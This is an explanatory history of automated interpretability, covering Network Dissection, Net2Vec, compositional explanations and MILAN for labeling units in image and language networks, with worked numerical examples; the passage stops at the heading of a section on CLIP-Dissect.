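# History of automated interpretability, 2017 to 2026

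## What automated interpretability explains, and how

Automated interpretability uses software to describe what the internal parts of a neural network respond to or do. Since 2023 the software has mostly been a language model. It usually produces a short phrase about a single internal unit, and researchers check whether the phrase helps them predict anything about that unit. The field is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain a network's behavior from the computations inside it.

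Neuronpedia, a website that hosts machine-written descriptions of units inside language models, has a page on one unit in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini described the unit as "instances of the word 'clean' and its variants" and added that this indicates a focus on cleanliness and organization. The part about the word is easy to check by giving the model sentences with and without "clean" and comparing how strongly the unit activates. It is much less clear what observation would refute the part about a focus on organization. Much of the field's history is an argument over how to test descriptions like this one.

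### Neurons and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then updates each token's list separately. After the last layer the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

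In language models, "neuron" normally means a unit inside the MLP. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one computational unit in the MLP's intermediate layer that outputs a single number. The neuron computes this number, called its activation, anew at every token.

Suppose the model processes the sentence "The lake froze in January." One neuron might produce these values, which are invented:

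| Token | The | lake | froze | in | January | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.0 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.1 |

This neuron could plausibly respond to cold weather, or to the word "froze", with "January" as an exception. More text can distinguish between these explanations. If the neuron outputs only 0.3 on "froze" in "The screen froze again", the word's spelling alone can't determine the output. The same word can produce different outputs because the attention blocks add information from other words, such as "lake" or "screen", before the neuron computes its output.

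A layer has thousands of neurons, and their activations at one token form a vector. "Activations" often means this whole vector. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations to lay readers as the long lists of numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out. Some methods explain single neurons, while others start from the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

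### Why researchers wanted to automate the work

Before automation, researchers interpreted neurons by hand. They collected the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly, called its top-activating examples, and looked for what those inputs had in common. This often worked in image models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of early-layer neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that clearly detect curves.

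Examining neurons by hand is impractical because language models have so many. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 307,200 neurons. At five minutes a neuron, one person would need 25,600 hours to examine them all, or nearly thirteen years of full-time work, and GPT-2 XL is tiny by current standards. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* puts the number of neurons in frontier models in the millions. Many researchers came to study learned features instead of neurons, but these are numerous too. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) reports millions of them in a single model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

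OpenAI said in 2023 that it was using GPT-4 to explain neurons because manual inspection is hard to apply to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. It also wanted to automate alignment research itself, and it expected the explanations to improve as the models writing them improved.

### Collect, explain, test

Most of the methods repeat the same three steps. Software collects evidence about a unit, something writes an explanation of that evidence, and something else tests the explanation on evidence the writer has not seen.

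The loop has three roles. The subject model is the network whose parts are being explained. The explainer is the model or program that writes the explanation. The scorer tests the explanation by using it to predict something about the subject model. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used GPT-2 XL as the subject model and GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer. None of the three has to be a language model. In work on image networks, for example, the explainer can be a program that compares a unit with a list of labeled concepts.

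Explanations are usually based on top-activating examples. According to the class notes *Automated Interpretability* by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), the OpenAI team ran 50,000 texts through the subject model and wrote each explanation from the 20 that activated the neuron most. A typical neuron is inactive most of the time, so a random sample of text would give the explainer mostly zero activations.

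But the texts that activate a neuron most strongly leave out its weaker activations, where it may respond to something else. If all 20 texts are about frozen lakes, the explainer also can't distinguish "cold weather" from "lakes in winter" or just the word "froze". And a neuron's top examples from news articles may look quite different from its top examples from computer code.

EleutherAI, a research group that builds open AI tools, gives the example of a unit that activates on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" covers every case where the unit is active, so it has high recall, but it also covers many cases where the unit is silent, so its precision is low. The explanation "stop after don't" has high precision but low recall, because it misses "won't stop". Both explanations would look fine next to a handful of top examples, so they need to be tested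 on fresh evidence.

In simulation scoring, a common test, the scorer predicts an activation for each token from the explanation alone, and the predictions are then correlated with the real values. Other tests only require the scorer to pick out the texts on which the unit is active. When the scorer is a language model, an explanation might help it predict the unit well in some way that a human reader could not use, a problem Atkinson and Feucht call steganography.

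The loop can also run more than once. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system that tests an explanation and revises it based on the results. For each test, the system writes 12 prompts that should activate the unit if the explanation is right and 12 matched prompts that should not. For one unit in Google's Gemma 2, the single-pass explanation was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. After revision, the top explanations all described the text as informal French, which the original explanation had not mentioned.

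That example is more persuasive than the overall numbers. A revised explanation ranked first for 79% of units when Gemini 2.5 Pro revised the explanations, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But each original was compared with up to four revisions, and with four, a random ordering would put a revision first 80% of the time.

### Polysemanticity, superposition and dictionaries

The loop assumes that a unit has a short explanation, but often it seems not to. A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that appear unrelated. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends partly on how broadly one defines a concept, as Tigges and colleagues note. For example, the words "froze" and "January" are closely related if weather counts as a single concept.

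Superposition is a hypothesis about why polysemantic neurons exist. It holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which the concepts share. Elhage and colleagues describe each concept as a direction in the space of activation vectors, with these directions almost at right angles to one another. A space with many dimensions has room for far more almost-perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, one active concept makes others appear slightly active. This interference stays low if each concept is rare, because few are then active at once.

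Elhage and colleagues showed this in networks small enough to check. One had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest, but when they were rarely active, it began to store extra ones in overlapping directions. They wrote that it was very unclear what to generalize from toy models to real networks.

The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues that superposition and polysemanticity are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. If there are more concepts than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one concept, so superposition implies polysemanticity. But polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. Suppose there are two neurons and two concepts, and one concept increases the activation of both neurons while the other increases the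 first neuron's activation and decreases the second's. Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

If superposition is right, single neurons are the wrong thing to explain, and one should look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding them. It is a second network, trained on the subject model's activation vectors, and it learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. The whole set is its dictionary. One direction in the set is a feature, and each feature has an activation of its own on every token. ("Feature" also has a looser meaning, any property of the input that a network represents, and Elhage and colleagues admit that they could not settle on a definition of that.)

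Here is the arithmetic for a layer of only three neurons, again with invented numbers. Say that at the token "froze" the layer's activation vector is (3.0, 5.2, 1.6). The dictionary contains a feature for cold weather with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a feature for past-tense verbs with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then

(3.0, 5.2, 1.6) = 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8).

The cold-weather feature has activation 5, the past-tense feature has activation 2, and every other feature in the dictionary is at zero. Cold weather contributes 4.0 of the middle neuron's 5.2 and the past tense contributes 1.2, so somebody studying that neuron alone would call it polysemantic. The two features also interfere with each other because their directions are not perpendicular. Measuring the vector along the cold-weather direction gives 5.96 instead of 5, and the extra 0.96 comes from the past-tense feature.

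Real dictionaries are much bigger. The "clean" unit on Neuronpedia is feature 22,826 in a dictionary of roughly 32,000 for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. That dictionary has eight times as many directions as the vector has numbers. A sparse autoencoder supplies a direction and an activation for each feature, but a person or a model still has to work out what the direction stands for, usually from top-activating examples. Dictionaries therefore gave automated explanation more units to label.

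Researchers now disagree about whether a second network was necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons can be understood directly.

### What activates a unit, what it does, and what a vector carries

"This neuron is about cold weather" could mean more than one thing, and different tests bear on different meanings.

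An explanation of a neuron can be read as a claim about what activates it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) uses a strict version of this claim, in which the neuron activates on all texts that refer to the concept in the explanation and on no others. Testing the claim requires only texts and a record of the neuron's activations on them.

An explanation can also be a claim about how the neuron affects the output. In that case, according to the same paper, the neuron must be a causal mediator of the concept. To test that, a researcher must intervene by changing the activation and observing the effect on the output. For example, a researcher could set the cold-weather neuron to zero and check whether the model becomes less likely to continue with "ice". Anthropic ran a similar intervention publicly in 2024, when it amplified a feature for the Golden Gate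 Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and the model began to mention the bridge in reply to most queries.

A description of what activates a neuron can be correct without explaining what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. Such a neuron might be signaling that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a count of sentences.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how a neuron affects the output: it multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. Very different texts can activate the same neuron, but the vector it adds changes only in size and sign. Part 1 gives an example from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, where one neuron adds "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper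 and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron looks clearly polysemantic, since it responds to both passwords and scripture.

Finally, an explanation can describe what information a whole activation vector carries at one token in one text. At "January" in the example sentence, the vector might encode that the text is about a lake, is in the past tense and reads like a weather report. Such an explanation makes no general claim about any neuron or feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tests these descriptions by reconstruction. One model describes the vector in words, and a second model, the scorer, reconstructs the vector from those words alone. A good reconstruction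 is evidence that the vector carries the information described, but it doesn't show whether the subject model uses that information, which again takes an intervention to find out.

### The nine cases by date

- April 2017: Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection* (2017), match the units of image networks to a fixed list of visual concepts.
- 2022: MILAN describes units of image networks in open-ended language.
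- May 2023: Bills and colleagues at OpenAI have GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL and score the explanations.
- 2023 and 2024: Anthropic trains sparse autoencoders on its language models and uses explanation scores to judge the features.
- 2024: EleutherAI publishes an open pipeline for labeling whole dictionaries.
- 2024: MAIA, an agent built on a language model, designs and runs its own experiments on units of image networks.
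- From 2024: Transluce and Goodfire build organizations around automated interpretability.
- May 2026: Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic train a model to put activation vectors into words.
- October and November 2026: Goodfire returns to single neurons and audits them with current language models.

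## Network Dissection, 2017: matching units to a fixed list of concepts

Bau and colleagues at MIT took their explanations from a fixed list of concepts. They gathered images in which people had already outlined lamps, legs, grass and hundreds of other things. For each unit of a network, a program found the concept whose outlines best matched the image regions where the unit was most active, and used the concept's name as the explanation.

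"Network Dissection" studied convolutional neural networks, the usual image classifiers of the time. A convolutional unit applies one small filter at every position of a coarse grid laid over the image, so it outputs a grid of activations, called its activation map. Because each activation has a location, a program can overlay the map on an outline that a person drew on the same image.

### Broden and the overlap score

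The concepts came from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections of labeled images. It has over 60,000 images labeled with 1,197 concepts, of which 584 are kinds of object, 11 are colors, and the rest are scenes, object parts, materials and textures. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

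For each unit, the program goes through these steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the label masks. Bilinear interpolation fills in the new pixels with weighted averages of their neighbors.
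4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These are the unit's active region.
5. Compare the active region with the mask of every concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Here M_k(x) is the active region of unit k in image x, L_c(x) is the mask of concept c in that image, and the bars denote the number of pixels. Both sums are over images with at least one label from the same category as c.

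Suppose the dataset had only three images and the concept was "lamp". The pixel counts are invented:

| Image | Active region | Lamp mask | Shared | Covered together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 10 | 12 | 6 | 16 |
| Bedroom | 4 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Street | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 8 | 32 |

The IoU is 8/32, or 0.25. The street image has no lamp, but it lowers the score because the unit was active there. The program repeats this for every concept and keeps the one with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept. To compare whole layers, Bau and colleagues count "unique detectors", the number of different concepts that have at least one unit, so ten lamp units count once.

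A cut-off of 0.04 is very lenient. If the active region and the mask are the same size, they reach it by sharing about 8% of their pixels. A score of 0.25 is excellent by this standard. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the paper, singles out bus and airplane units for scoring above 0.25.

The scores are low partly because the threshold fixes the size of the active region at about 0.5% of all positions, however large the concept is. If a color fills 10% of all pixels, a unit that is active only on that color can't score above 0.05. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable, which gives some support to comparisons between networks but less to any single label.

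The program also doesn't test its labels on new data. It picks the concept with the highest IoU on Broden from 1,197 candidates and reports that same IoU as the label's score. With so many candidates, some will overlap with a unit by chance, so the human ratings and the rotation experiment are more informative tests.

### What human raters made of the labels

Bau and colleagues tested Network Dissection's labels on AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional layers, trained to recognize scenes on Places205 (2.4 million images in 205 categories). They started from phrases that people had written about the same units for a 2015 paper by Zhou and others, and kept the units for which raters agreed with the phrase. For each of these units, raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether a given phrase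 described most of the patches. The raters did not know whether a phrase came from a person or from Network Dissection.

| Layer | Units | Interpretable to people | Color or texture | Object | Human phrase accepted | Program's label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
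| 5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

Almost all the interpretable units in the first layer are about color or texture, while objects dominate in the last. The program's labels also get better with depth, but the percentages leave out the units that people could not interpret. In the fifth layer, 71% of 194 units is about 138, or 54% of the whole layer. The same calculation gives 22% for the first layer.

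Acceptance also varied with the type of label. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 75% of the object labels but only 39% of the texture labels. The program labelled one unit in the fourth layer "chequered", while people had written "windows", and both could be fair descriptions of the same patches. The raters saw only the strongest activations, so even a label they accepted might not fit the rest.

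### Which networks had more detectors

Zhou and colleagues ranked networks by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer. ResNet came first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, so deeper designs mostly ranked higher. The researchers acknowledged that this count might favor large networks. When they divided it by the number of units in the layer, VGG came first.

The task a network was trained on also affected which detectors it developed. Networks trained to recognize scenes had more detectors than networks trained to recognize single objects, presumably because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to colorize black-and-white photographs developed almost no color detectors, which makes sense, since its inputs had no color. Networks trained on tasks like colorization, which don't require human labels, had many texture detectors and few object detectors.

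A unit's concept could also change with further training. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet's object photographs and trained it further on scenes. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 139 kept their concept. When a unit changed, its old and new concepts often shared a color or texture. For example, a unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector.

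### The rotation experiment

Each unit is one axis of a layer's activation space, but one could measure the same activation vectors along other axes. If one rotates the axes of a lamp unit and a grass unit by 45 degrees, the first new axis gives 0.71 × lamp + 0.71 × grass, and the second gives 0.71 times the difference between lamp and grass. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it, but neither new axis represents lamps alone.

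Szegedy and others had reported in 2013 that random combinations of units were just as interpretable as the units themselves. If so, individual units would not be special, and matching one to a concept would tell us little about how the network organizes its information, since nearly any combination of units would also match a concept.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer and ran Network Dissection on the 256 new directions. They found 80% fewer unique detectors than in the original units. The number fell gradually as they rotated the axes further. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and found a large drop in unique detectors in both.

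To check that rotation did not make the representation less useful, Bau and colleagues froze the lower layers of a scene classifier and retrained the upper ones, once on the original representation and once on a rotated one. Accuracy started at 50.3% and rose to 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it. A network can therefore be about as accurate with far fewer interpretable units. Networks trained with batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activations, also had far fewer detectors, and they suspected that something similar to rotation happens during that training.

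This is the strongest result in the paper. It shows that single units line up with human concepts much better than random directions do. Other directions might line up even better, but Network Dissection didn't search for them. Random directions still had about a fifth as many unique detectors as single units, so a match that barely passes the cut-off is weak evidence that a unit represents a concept.

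One of the rotated directions looked like a very consistent head detector in the images that activated it most, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. Someone who looked only at those images would have missed the difference.

### Net2Vec: concepts spread over several units

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, searched for better directions. They argued that looking only at the strongest activations favors units that are easy to interpret and may not be typical. They also noted that a layer has far fewer units than there are concepts in a complex scene, so at least some concepts must depend on combinations of units. Elhage and colleagues later made a similar counting argument part of the superposition hypothesis.

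They turned the question around. Network Dissection starts from a unit and looks for a concept, while Net2Vec starts from a concept and looks for the units that identify it. For "dog", it learns a weight w_k for every unit in the layer and predicts a mask:

M(x; w) = σ( Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k] )

A_k is the activation of unit k at a pixel, T_k is the same 0.5% threshold as before, and the indicator 1[·] is 1 if the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Each active unit adds its weight, which can be negative, to the sum. The function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and the pixel counts as "dog" if that value is above one half. Putting all the weight on one unit gives the single-unit detector.

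Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights on one part of Broden and computed the IoU on another, so unlike the original procedure, theirs tested the result on fresh data. They did this for 682 concepts, mostly in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts in the fifth layer and 91.6% in the first. Even for simple concepts such as some colors, the combination was up to four times as good. Most of the concepts for which it did worse had fewer than a hundred training images or were objects that took up less than 1% of the picture.

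Most concepts didn't need the whole layer. Performance in the fifth layer peaked at about 8 units for materials and parts and 16 for objects, while colors needed 128. Units also helped represent several concepts. Unit 66 in that layer appears to detect the torsos of farm animals, and it is active on sheep, horses and cows, so labeling it with any one of those names would be misleading.

This result is compatible with the rotation result, because a single unit can be a much better lamp detector than a random direction and still be worse than a direction chosen specifically to find lamps. But Net2Vec shows only that the information can be read out from several units. Neither paper tested whether the network itself reads it out with similar weights.

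### Compositional explanations: formulas instead of single words

The problem with the farm-animal unit could also lie in the vocabulary. If the only labels available are "sheep", "horse" and "cow", "sheep OR horse OR cow" would be a better explanation than any single label. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) still explained single units and scored the explanations by IoU, but allowed them to combine labels with AND, OR and NOT.

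There are far too many formulas to try them all, so the program uses beam search. It starts with the ten best single concepts. It then extends each by one more concept in every allowed way, scores the results, keeps the ten best and repeats, up to a length of ten concepts.

Their main subject model was ResNet-18, trained on scenes, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. With three concepts the IoU rises to 0.12, and with ten it reaches 0.17. The longest formula has the form

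(bullring OR pitch OR tennis court OR five more sports grounds) AND NOT football field AND NOT railing.

The unit seems to detect sports grounds in general but, oddly, not football fields. Across all units, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and that 31% were polysemantic. Among the meaningful ones, 28 had formulas whose words seem unrelated at first. One was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, which a person can infer from the formula but the program can't identify because Broden has no label for them.

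They also applied the method to text, using a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The concepts were mostly words and parts of speech. Several units followed crude rules, such as treating the word "nobody" in the second sentence as a sign of contradiction. In the image network, the better a unit was explained, the more accurate the network tended to be when that unit was active (a correlation of 0.31). In the text network the correlation was negative (−0.60), probably because a unit that a short rule can describe is likely to be taking a shortcut.

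A longer formula gives the search more chances to fit the same pixels, so some rise in IoU is guaranteed. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) compared single concepts with three-concept formulas on other measures and found little difference. On average, only 14% of a unit's active region lay inside the labeled concept for single concepts, and 15% for formulas.

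Beam search can also miss the best formula. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) developed an algorithm that provably finds the best formula under the usual restrictions. They found that where concepts overlap, 10–40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best.

### What overlap can't show

In all of this work, an explanation counts as good if the unit's strongest activations fall on the same pixels as a concept that people have labeled. Apart from the text experiment, this standard limits the methods to a particular kind of network and dataset. *CoSy* (2024), a later method for evaluating neuron descriptions, notes that both Network Dissection and the formula search need images with outlined concepts and mainly suit convolutional units.

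The threshold discards 99.5% of a unit's activations. Fong and Vedaldi found many images of dogs in which the best single dog unit scored zero, often because none of its activations passed the threshold. These zeros don't show up in the dataset-wide IoU, which adds up the pixels from all images before computing the score. Zhou and colleagues chose a strict threshold because, with a looser one, a unit for paintings and a unit for horses both got the label "brown".

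La Rosa and colleagues examined the weaker activations that Network Dissection discards. They divided each unit's nonzero activations into five ranges and searched for a formula of concepts to describe each range. In ResNet-18, the lowest range got a default label such as "black OR blue OR grey" 93% of the time, and untrained networks got the same kinds of labels, which suggests that the weakest activations carry little that these concepts can capture. In the middle ranges, by contrast, one unit's formulas involved windmills, closets and amusement parks, depending on how strongly it was active. Across all five ranges, about 85% of units looked polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found using only the strongest activations, though La Rosa and colleagues call these judgments subjective. Tigges and colleagues reported in 2026 that removing the weakest 92.2% of a language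 model's neuron activations raised its loss by only 2.9%, but the remaining 7.8% is still over fifteen times the share that Network Dissection examines.

Overlap also doesn't measure how a unit affects the network's output. Mu and Andreas got closest to testing this, by using the formulas to decide how to edit images. One unit that contributed to the prediction "swimming hole" had the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and when they made the water blue, the prediction changed to "grotto". This is good evidence that the formula is useful, but recoloring the water changes the activations of many units at once, so it can't isolate the effect of this one. Mu and Andreas warned against treating the explanations as causal proof, or a missing explanation as proof that a concept is absent.

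The fixed list was perhaps the most obvious limit. A unit that responds to something missing from Broden gets a poor label or none, and so looks the same as a unit with no clear meaning. Zhou and colleagues gave "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept that is hard to name. They also noted that some units might be too specific for the list, such as one for the leg of a wooden stool, which would score badly on "chair". Formulas that combine listed concepts allow more labels but add no new concepts to the list. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, make the same criticism of early methods for language models, which could miss anything a model had learned that researchers had not thought to include.

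Adding concepts to the list took a lot of work because people had to outline each one in many images. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model to draw the outlines, so users can add any concept they can name, but they still have to think of it first. MILAN had already dropped the list in 2022 and described units in open-ended language.

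## MILAN, 2022: describing units in open-ended language

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), Hernandez, Schwettmann, Bau and colleagues introduced MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), which replaced the list of concepts with a model that writes its own descriptions. One of their examples is a unit in a scene classifier that is active on patches of grass near animals but not on grass alone. Network Dissection could at best have labeled this unit "grass".

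### Sixty thousand human descriptions

To train such a model, the researchers needed human descriptions of units. Existing caption datasets describe the whole scene in a single picture, but MILAN had to describe what certain regions of several pictures have in common. The researchers therefore collected their own dataset, MILANNOTATIONS.

MILAN's dataset of human descriptions covers about 20,000 units from seven networks. Four are classifiers (AlexNet and ResNet-152, each trained once on ImageNet's objects and once on Places365's scenes), two are versions of the image generator BigGAN, and one is DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. For each unit, the researchers took the 15 images that activated it most and highlighted the regions where its activation was in the top 1%. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each summarized the highlighted regions in one sentence. They spent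 about 30 seconds on each description and earned eight cents for it, so wages totaled roughly $5,000.

The workers often disagreed about what a unit's images showed. For one AlexNet unit they wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". All three are reasonable descriptions of the same 15 images, but only the second suggests that the unit would respond to a picture of a comb.

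### Choosing the most informative description

MILAN consists of two trained models and a rule for combining them. The first model is a captioner. A pretrained image classifier converts each of the 15 images into a vector, using only features from the highlighted region. These features come from early and late layers of the classifier, so the vector can represent colors and edges as well as objects. The captioner takes the 15 vectors and generates a description word by word, estimating p(d | E), the probability that a person would write description d for the image regions E.

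The second model is a small language model trained on the descriptions without the images. It estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write the description d regardless of the unit.

A captioner on its own tends to choose phrases that are safe for many units. As Hernandez told MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems*, "dog" may be an accurate description of a lot of units in an image classifier, but it isn't very informative. He wanted descriptions as specific as "the left side of ears on German shepherds". MILAN therefore looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the image regions:

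PMI(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

The PMI is high if people are much more likely to write d for these regions than for units in general. In practice the plain formula produced ungrammatical descriptions, because subtracting log p(d) penalizes common words like "the". Hernandez and colleagues reduced the penalty with a weight λ, which they set to 0.2:

weighted PMI(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

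Suppose a unit's top images all show the faces of dogs. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural:

| Description | p(d \| E) | p(d) | PMI | Weighted PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| things | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.69 | −1.70 |
| dog faces | 0.08 | 0.002 | 3.69 | −1.28 |
| dog muzzle spaniel | 0.0005 | 0.000005 | 4.61 | −5.16 |

The captioner alone would rank "things" highest, because it has the highest p(d | E). But people write "things" about all sorts of units, so seeing these images only doubles its probability, while it makes "dog faces" 40 times as likely. Plain PMI would rank the garbled third phrase highest, because that phrase is improbable for these images but even more improbable in general. The weighted version ranks "dog faces" highest. As a further safeguard, MILAN applies the rule only to 50 candidates to which the captioner assigns high probability.

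With such a small weight, a vague phrase can still score highest. If the captioner gave "things" a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.10, its weighted PMI would be −1.01, higher than that of "dog faces". The rule also compares a description only with what people write about other units. MILAN doesn't use images on which the unit is inactive, so it can't penalize a description that fits those images too.

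### Agreement with human descriptions

To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues held back some of the human descriptions and measured how closely MILAN's matched them. They used BERTScore, which compares two texts by the similarity of the vectors that a language model assigns to their words. It gives credit for near-synonyms, and a higher score means closer agreement. In the main comparison, they trained MILAN on six networks and tested it on the seventh:

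| Network held back | Compositional explanations | Network Dissection | Captioner alone | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

MILAN beat the captioner alone on all four networks, so the mutual-information rule seems to help. The near-zero scores for compositional explanations are weaker evidence against that method than they appear, because people don't describe pictures with logical formulas, and BERTScore penalizes a formula's extra terms whether or not the formula fits the unit.

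MILAN also transferred to kinds of networks that weren't in its training data. After training only on convolutional networks, it scored 0.34 on the vision transformer, about the same as on convolutional networks it hadn't seen. It scored 0.28 when trained on AlexNet and tested on ResNet-152, and 0.35 when the two were swapped. Its lowest score was 0.27, when it was trained on the image generators and tested on the classifiers.

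These scores are hard to interpret because people agree so little with each other. The average BERTScore between workers describing the same unit was between 0.17 and 0.27, depending on the network, which is lower than MILAN's agreement with the workers. This doesn't mean MILAN describes units better than people do, because it may simply have learned to write the most typical phrase. Its descriptions averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for people, and used about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600. In *DeViL* (2023), two newer captioning models trained on MILANNOTATIONS scored only slightly higher than MILAN, averaging 0.381 and 0.382 against its 0.362.

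MILAN's failures included wrong descriptions of unfamiliar things, such as "noodle dishes" for brass instruments. It produced "similar color patterns" where a person wrote "sea life". It also described a crowd as "athletes", probably because it relied on the rest of the picture instead of the highlighted region. Hernandez and colleagues called the whole comparison a sanity check and said the real test was whether the descriptions were useful.

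### Finding face units and removing text units

The MILAN paper reports three uses for the descriptions. In the first, the researchers described every unit of a ResNet-18, removed units in an order based on the wording of their descriptions, and measured the network's accuracy. Removing units whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions hurt accuracy more than removing random units. Accuracy fell less than with random removal when they removed units whose descriptions combined very dissimilar words, such as "dog faces and cupcakes".

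The second use was a privacy audit. Other researchers had trained 12 classifiers on a version of ImageNet with all human faces blurred. Hernandez and colleagues ran MILAN on these and on matching classifiers trained on the normal images, searched the descriptions for words like "face" and "nose", and checked the results by hand. They found 213 units selective for human faces in the networks trained on normal images and 142, only a third fewer, in those trained on blurred images. Some of the 142 seemed to respond more strongly to the faces of women or of Asian people. The manual check would have caught units that MILAN wrongly described as face units, but not face units that it described as something else, so both counts could be too low.

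For the third use, the researchers built a classifier with a known flaw. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten object classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. On test images with a random class name in the corner, the network was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 69.9% without the misleading text. MILAN used the word "text", "word" or "letter" in its descriptions of 300 of the 1,024 units examined. The researchers removed these units one at a time, starting with those that mattered least for accuracy on ordinary validation images. Removing 13 raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points. Applying the same procedure to all units raised it by less than one point.

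This experiment is the paper's best evidence that the descriptions are useful, because its result depends on how the units affect the output. However, removing the units recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, and the researchers used the misleading test images to choose how many units to remove, which was 13. A stopping rule that used only the validation images would have removed eight units and gained 3.1 points. The experiment also tests "text" as a label for a group of units, so it provides little evidence about whether any single description is accurate.

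### CLIP-Dissect: matching without a captioner

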